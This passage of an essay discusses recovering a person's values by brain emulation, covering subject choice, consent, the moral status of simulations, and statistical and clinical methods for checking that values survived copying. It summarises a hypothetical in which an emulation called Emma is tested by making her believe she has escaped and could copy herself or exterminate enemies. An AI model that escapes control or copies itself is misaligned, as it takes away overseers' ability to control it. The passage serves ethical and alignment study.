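The chain can drift as well. Joan might trust tomorrow's Joan, who trusts the next day's, and so on for ten years, yet be horrified by the Joan at the end. For a living subject, the 2021 version is still clearly better, because it needs so little simulation. If Joan is dead, there is no tomorrow's Joan to delegate to. She might have named her child as her successor, but the AI would then learn more and more about what her child values. To keep the chain focused on Joan's values, engineers would need to simulate her.

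### Whose brain

Recovering Joan's values requires simulating Joan's own brain, but if an AI is going to act for everyone, the choice of subject is contentious. In the 2012 discussion, one person asked what would happen if the scheme simulated Hitler. Another thought a village fool would fail at the task and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person wouldn't. Christiano answered by discussing how intelligent the AI has to be, which left the question about the subject open. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls the chosen person a "philosopher-sovereign" and predicts that the choice will be extremely controversial. It adds that even a perfect prediction of that person's conclusions wouldn't prove them right.

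The subject could speak for other people by bringing them into the simulation and listening to them, but whether this happens depends on who the subject is. Joan would probably invite the neighbour whose promise conflicts with hers, while Fred probably wouldn't invite Steve, at least not for advice.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* proposes simulating many people instead, possibly everyone, and looking for a consensus. This is fairer and closer to coherent extrapolated volition, but it requires data about each person. The people simulated may also disagree, as Joan and her neighbour do about diverting the water.

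Combining many brains into one is the worst option for recovering values. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that does this to create an emulation called Emma. Many of her initial settings are averages across thousands of volunteers' brains, and at first she has hardly any beliefs or desires. If the two women by the rivers were combined this way, the resulting woman would probably have promised nobody anything, because the synapses that hold one woman's promise have no exact counterparts in the other's brain.

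### What Joan can agree to

Joan agreed to a scan after her death. The simulated Joan would remember agreeing, and at first she would presumably agree again for the same reasons. But she is the one who has to spend centuries at the terminal, and the living Joan had no idea what that would be like. Volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw whenever they want. If the simulated Joan withdraws in her third year, the engineers lose their answer and have to find out whether she wants a rest, a different life or no life at all.

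They would be tempted to restore her to the morning before she objected and explain things more tactfully. With enough attempts they could probably get a Joan who agrees, but her consent would mean very little. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about Emma, whose makers might shape her until she would accept constant monitoring. If they got her consent through deception and brainwashing, relying on it would be objectionable.

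Consent to one simulation also doesn't obviously cover a million. All the copies start with the same memory of agreeing, but each then lives through a separate day, and most stop existing when that day ends. Anyone Joan reconstructs for company hasn't agreed to anything. Fred could use the computer to simulate Steve and take revenge on him over and over.

### What happened to Emma

In Bradley and Saad's story, set in 2080, Emma spends the equivalent of several million years reaching a state like dreaming or psychosis, and about another million years becoming coherent. The company then tests her by making her believe that she has escaped and giving her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her brain. It also puts her through bereavement and betrayal to check that her goals survive them. This stage lasts about ten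 million years for her and just under two years for the company. The company then tests groups of her copies for another ten billion subjective years before selling her widely as labour. For office work, she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma. These include creating her for its own purposes, deleting unwanted versions of her, and making her suffer. The company also deceives her, brainwashes her, monitors her thoughts, confines her, limits her abilities, and makes her work without pay. Many of these wrongs are uncontroversial once we accept that Emma can be wronged at all. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems. They don't predict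 that a typical emulation would suffer all of this, or claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

Recovering Joan's values should involve fewer of these wrongs. Engineers who want to know what she values have no reason to brainwash her, since that would destroy the information they need, but they do have reasons to deceive her. They could ask her whether she would give up the river to pay for her child's treatment, but she might not know. They would learn more by making her believe that her child was dying. To get a reliable result, they might do this to a thousand copies, each of whom would go through it for the first time.

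Deletion is also hard to justify. Bradley and Saad argue that the company can't easily call it self-defence, because the early Emmas threatened nobody and the company itself created any danger the later ones posed. If the company said that deletion saves Emma from a miserable existence, it would be admitting that her existence is miserable. Engineers could store the copies of Joan instead of deleting them. At 3.5 petabytes each, 1.1 million copies that had each run for one day would fill nearly four zettabytes, about a quarter of the world's storage capacity in 2025. Saving only what changed in each copy during its day would take far less space. It is debatable how much being stored helps a Joan whom nobody intends to restart.

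### Would anyone be there?

None of this, including deleting her, would wrong the simulated Joan if she had no experiences. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he thought a simulated mind wouldn't be a real mind either. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, think an ordinary computer simulating a brain would have little or no consciousness, however accurate the simulation.

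The philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would keep saying that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience could be fading as this happened, and takes this as a reason to think that the right organisation is enough for consciousness. Asking Joan wouldn't settle the dispute, because an accurate simulation would insist that it was conscious whether or not it was.

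In their story, Bradley and Saad assume that the science of consciousness strongly suggests a perfect emulation would be conscious, but their argument doesn't need such strong evidence. They hold that a being merits moral consideration if, on our evidence, there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. A detailed emulation of Joan would probably meet that standard today, because experts disagree about whether it would be conscious.

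Christiano's procedure might avoid the problem, since an AI that reasons only in outline about what Joan would conclude doesn't create anyone. But the AI's goal gives it a reason to predict her conclusions as accurately as it can, and the best predictions might come from simulating her in detail. Designers could forbid the AI to simulate anyone in more than rough outline, but its estimates of Joan's values would then be worse, especially where she differs from other people.

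## Checking that the values survived the copying

Before an AI acts on what the simulated Joan wants, somebody has to check that the real Joan wanted it too. The natural way is to ask both the same questions. But the scan destroys Joan's brain, so she has to answer before it, and nobody can ask her anything more afterwards. No one has run such a check on a person, but psychologists have measured how consistently people answer moral questions, and neurologists have long treated patients whose values changed while much of their memory remained.

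### What to record before the scan

The engineers need a record of Joan to compare with the simulation. Her choices are the easiest part to score. She says what she would do in a large number of situations, then answers many of the same questions again a few weeks later. Some choices should cost her real money, because Park and colleagues' simulations matched people's survey answers much better than their behaviour in games with real stakes.

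She should also explain her choices, because a simulated Joan who had lost the promise might make the same payments for a different reason. The engineers shouldn't assume her explanations are accurate, since she may be as wrong about herself as Fred is. They only need to check that her explanations match the ones Joan gave.

The engineers can test whether the simulation retrieves the past or invents it by asking about private memories that appear in no document they use, such as what Joan's father was wearing when he asked her to look after the river. They could also ask about events that never happened and count how many the simulation claims to remember. Living people accept some false suggestions, so Joan has to take the same test for comparison.

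Finally, Joan should respond to situations she has never faced, such as the offer of a dirtier river. The engineers must keep these answers sealed until the model is finished. If the simulation fails and they adjust it until it passes, they have trained it on the test. Each failure uses up one sealed set, so Joan should leave several.

It would be best to repeat the baseline measurements over several years. If a disease had begun to change Joan before she died, a perfect copy would match her last baseline but not the earlier ones. Somebody, preferably Joan while she was well, would have to decide which version of her to recover.

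### Scoring the simulation against Joan's own consistency

Joan won't always give the same answer to the same question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), researchers asked people ten times over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, changing only the order of presentation. On controversial cases, people changed their answers 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision hard. The spread between people was about as large as the average, so the engineers need to measure how often Joan herself changes her answers.

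*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses a design that could help explain Joan's inconsistency. Participants saw six scenarios twice in each of up to five sessions. If Joan contradicts herself within an hour, the cause is probably noise. If she agrees with herself within each session but not between sessions, she may really have changed her mind. The researchers also shuffled the details so that people wouldn't recognise the questions. Joan's engineers should do the same, because an accurate copy would remember taking the test and might repeat her old answers. They also need a patient subject, since only 404 of the 1,410 participants gave valid answers in three or more sessions.

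Suppose Joan repeats her answers 80% of the time, and the simulation matches 68% of them. Its normalised score is

0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85

A score of 1 would mean that the simulation matches Joan as often as she matches herself, which is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose every question is yes or no, and Joan gives her usual answer with probability q. Two of her answers agree if both are usual or both are unusual, so

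q² + (1 − q)² = 0.80, which gives q ≈ 0.89

A simulation that always gave Joan's usual answer would match 89% of her recorded answers and score 1.11. One that reversed her usual answer on 11% of the questions, and otherwise gave it, would match 80% and score exactly 1. This second simulation would get the same questions wrong every time, whereas Joan departs from her usual answer on different questions each time. The engineers should therefore ask both Joan and the simulation each question several times and compare their usual answers.

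Neuroscientists make a similar correction when they test models of brain activity. They estimate the noise ceiling, which is how well any model could predict a noisy recording, and judge the model against it. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) argues that the usual estimates are too low, which makes models look better than they are. The same could happen with Joan if she was tired when she took the second test. If her true consistency is 85%, the simulation's score falls from 0.85 to 0.80.

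### How many questions?

A small test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose the engineers want to tell 80% agreement from 75%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With separate questions for the two conditions, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Joan answers 1,090 questions twice, to measure her consistency, and another 1,090 once, to compare her answers with the simulation's. At half a minute per answer, this takes her about 27 hours. With only 100 questions in each condition, the engineers would detect the difference about 14% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the values survived.

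Using the same questions for both comparisons could greatly reduce the number needed. If Joan and the simulation tend to fail to match her earlier answers on the same hard questions, most of the noise cancels. For example, suppose that Joan matches her earlier answer and the simulation doesn't on 10% of the questions, and the reverse happens on 5%. About 470 questions would then be enough to detect this difference.

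Even on a huge test, the error that matters most may barely change the overall score. If 5 of 1,000 questions concern Joan's promise and the simulation gets all five backwards, its overall agreement falls by at most half a percentage point. Another simulation might lose five percentage points through scattered errors about restaurants and films and still be a much better guide to what she valued.

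The engineers can find the reversed promise if they score those five questions separately. Suppose Joan answers questions about the promise the same way 95% of the time, and her lapses are independent. The chance that a faithful copy would get at least four of the five wrong is

5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 33,000. Even if the engineers test 200 commitments this way, the chance of a single false alarm is only about 0.6%. A strong commitment is therefore easy to check, as long as someone thought to ask about it. Joan can help by listing the commitments she would least like to lose. A commitment that nobody listed could still be backwards.

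### Patients whose values changed

A person or a machine can keep its intelligence while its goals change. A simulated Joan who remembers her schooldays and does the crossword as quickly as ever might therefore seem intact even if her values have changed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. The review is about AI, but some patients show a limited version of this separation between intelligence and goals.

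The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia disrupts the prefrontal cortex. Patients may become dishonest, lose empathy and stop caring about social rules, often while their memory is still fairly good. In Alzheimer's disease, memory usually fails first. Strohminger and Nichols used this difference in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015) to investigate what makes someone seem like a different person. They surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

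The respondents rated the patient's symptoms and how much each of 64 traits had changed. They also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. Their average rating of how much the patient was still "the same person underneath", on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally.

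Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted the loss of identity, controlling for the others. The coefficient was 0.73 for moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and 0.15 for language problems, where 0 means no relationship. Amnesia, depression and changes in traits unrelated to morality, such as curiosity and humour, had no measurable effect.

This is good evidence that a family can lose the person they knew while the memories remain, but it doesn't show that memory is unimportant. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the coefficient for amnesia was 0.28, which wasn't statistically significant, but with 114 patients it is hard to rule out a modest effect. Each respondent also made both sets of ratings, so a wife who felt she was living with a stranger may have judged her husband's honesty more harshly.

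The study also measured general moral traits, but recovering a person's values requires more than recovering those traits. A simulated Joan who had forgotten her father's request might still be as honest, generous and loyal as ever, and her family would recognise her at once.

Drugs can change what people pursue without changing what they know. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, describe how some people who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease begin to gamble, overspend, gorge on sweets or become hypersexual. When doctors lower the dose after brain surgery, some patients become apathetic instead.

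A simulated Joan with the wrong dopamine signals might likewise bet the river money on a horse or never get round to paying the trust, and a memory test wouldn't reveal the fault.

### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into brain regions that control movement. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease when drugs no longer work well enough. The circuits for emotion and motivation run close by, so the pulses might affect them too. Researchers disagree about how often the treatment changes personality, partly because they have measured these changes in different ways.

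*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* gives one of the more worrying results. Seventeen patients, typically four years after surgery, compared themselves with how they used to be. Twelve said they had become less extraverted, and eleven less conscientious. Fourteen of their close relatives said the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more prone to worry and low mood. But the patients and relatives had to remember what the patient was like years earlier, and the disease had kept getting worse since then.

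In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked each patient before surgery to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The patient and a partner, usually a spouse, rated how strongly the patient showed them before surgery and again six and twelve months after. Among the 49 pairs who finished, the average ratings rose. Four patients reported a substantial decline in something they valued, and 23 reported a substantial increase.

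The average alone would have hidden those four patients. With so small a sample, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The study also had no comparison group of similar patients without surgery, so it can't show that the stimulation caused the changes.

Wilt and colleagues had earlier reviewed the research and found very little evidence that broad traits such as extraversion change. However, most of the studies were small, only one was a randomised trial, and few examined patients' goals or values. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues accept that ethicists' claims should match the evidence, but want to scale back the concern without dismissing it.

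Large changes are probably uncommon, but the published cases can't show how uncommon, because nobody asked most patients about them. Whether a patient seems changed also depends on which dates are compared. *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* reports some changes that faded within months and others that lasted. In one study covered by the review *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, surgery helped some patients return to how they were before the disease. These patients have changed since the month before surgery, but they have recovered if the comparison is with ten years earlier.

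Most of these patients remained recognisably themselves while electrodes stimulated their brains, which is some reassurance about copying. But the patients kept all their own synapses, and a simulation might not reproduce all of them.

### What a faulty simulation would look like

Different faults should show up in different tests. Nobody has a simulated person to examine, so the signs below are predictions based on evidence about patients and on how the models work.

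| Fault | Likely sign | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | She accepts a good argument, then returns to her old view once the conversation moves on | Give her a new fact, change the subject, and ask again the next day |
| Wrong update rules | She matches Joan at first, but her mood shifts, or she learns and forgets at the wrong speed | Repeat the baseline after simulated weeks and months |
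| Dopamine signals too strong or too weak | She takes reckless risks, or stops bothering with things she says she values | Offer choices with real costs, and see whether she follows through |
| Missing hormones or body signals | She knows what she promised, but it hardly moves her, and hunger or tiredness never affects her answers | Compare her reactions with recordings of Joan when rested, hungry and upset |
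| Lost memories filled with inventions | She tells fluent stories with wrong details and accepts events that never happened | Use the private memories and the false ones |
| Gaps filled with average human data | Her answers move towards what most people would say | Ask about matters on which Joan was unusual |

A simulated Joan who never changes her mind might be unable to retain anything new, or she might be stubborn, as the real Joan was about the river. To tell the difference, the engineers could teach her something unrelated to her values, such as the rules of a card game. If she has forgotten the rules by the next day, the simulation has a problem with learning.

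Engineers can also check a simulation for invented memories in a way that doctors can't check a patient. They could start several copies from the same state, add a little random noise to each, and ask what Joan's father was wearing. If one copy says a green coat and another a grey jumper, at least one is inventing the detail. If they all agree, the memory may be real, or they may all have filled the gap with the same plausible guess, so the engineers still need Joan's own answer.

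The engineers could also run two copies that differ only in the strength of the dopamine signals. Doctors can do something similar by turning a patient's stimulator off and on. If the copies make different choices, the engineers know that dopamine strength affects Joan's values, but they need the baseline to tell which strength is right.

### "I haven't changed"

The engineers will surely ask the simulated Joan whether she feels like herself. To answer, she has to compare her present values with her memory of the old ones, and both come from the same scan. If the scan lost her promise, it may also have lost any memory of caring about it, in which case she could sincerely say that nothing has changed.

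Strohminger and Nichols questioned relatives and friends partly because people with dementia are often unaware of their condition, and the worse their memory, the less able they are to compare themselves with the past. Patients with good memories may miss changes too. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, researchers tested 40 patients before surgery and again three months after stimulation began. Relatives reported that the patients thought ahead less before acting than they had before surgery. According to *Becoming more oneself?*, the patients rated themselves as unchanged in this respect. The researchers used many scales, so this one result could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if people can't see some of their own changes.

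A small calculation shows how little the simulated Joan's word is worth. Suppose half of all simulations are faithful. A faithful one says she is unchanged 99% of the time, and a faulty one says so 90% of the time. These figures are invented. If she says she is unchanged, the chance that she is faithful rises from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

If she says that something is wrong, the probability that her values survived falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%. The engineers should therefore take her complaints seriously and put little weight on her reassurances.

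Her family's opinion would help, though relatives miss things too. In Merner and colleagues' study, patients and partners each reported substantial declines in four patients, but not always the same declines. One patient but no partner reported a decline in a virtue from the group that includes integrity and commitment to family, while one partner but no patient reported a decline in kindness or generosity.

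A blind test would be fairer than having Joan's relatives meet the simulation and decide whether it seems like her. They could read her sealed answers to unfamiliar questions alongside the simulation's answers and guess which are hers. If they can't do better than chance, the simulation is at least good enough to convince the people who knew her best. But they might still be unable to judge whether it kept a commitment she never mentioned to them.

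### Copying errors and ordinary change

Joan would have changed if she had lived, so a simulation that differs from her baseline after five years might be a bad copy, or a good copy that has grown older. The engineers can distinguish the two by testing the simulation immediately, before it has had time to change. They should restart it from the same saved state for each group of questions, so that answering one group doesn't affect its answers to the next. Any difference from the baseline larger than Joan's ordinary inconsistency is then a copying error.

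In an invented example, Joan took the same test at several points in her life. Differences that appear some time after the copying are harder to interpret, but her earlier results show how fast she used to change.

| | Agreement at the start | Agreement after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Joan with her own earlier answers | 80% | 72% |
| Simulation A with Joan's last answers | 79% | 71% |
| Simulation B with Joan's last answers | 68% | 61% |
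| Simulation C with Joan's last answers | 79% | 50% |

Simulation A looks normal on both tests. Simulation B was wrong from the start and has since changed at about the usual speed, which suggests that the scan or the model missed something. Simulation C began well and changed far too fast, so the engineers should suspect its update rules, or something that happened to her in those five years.

The speed of a change isn't enough to show whether the copy is faulty, because a person can change quickly for good reasons. If the simulated Joan gives up the river after learning that the trust has been poisoning it, the real one might well have done the same. If her loyalty fades over five years without any new fact or argument, a fault is more likely. Long deliberation makes this harder to judge, since the simulated Joan may have reasons that nobody else can follow.

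Researchers can't check changes like these against a living Joan, but they could get part of an answer from animals. They could train a large group of mice to prefer one place to another, scan half of them, let the others live on, and see whether the preference fades at the same rate in the simulations as in the living mice. That would test how well the update rules work on average for a simple preference. The researchers still wouldn't know whether Joan would have been giving a tenth of her income to the river at eighty.
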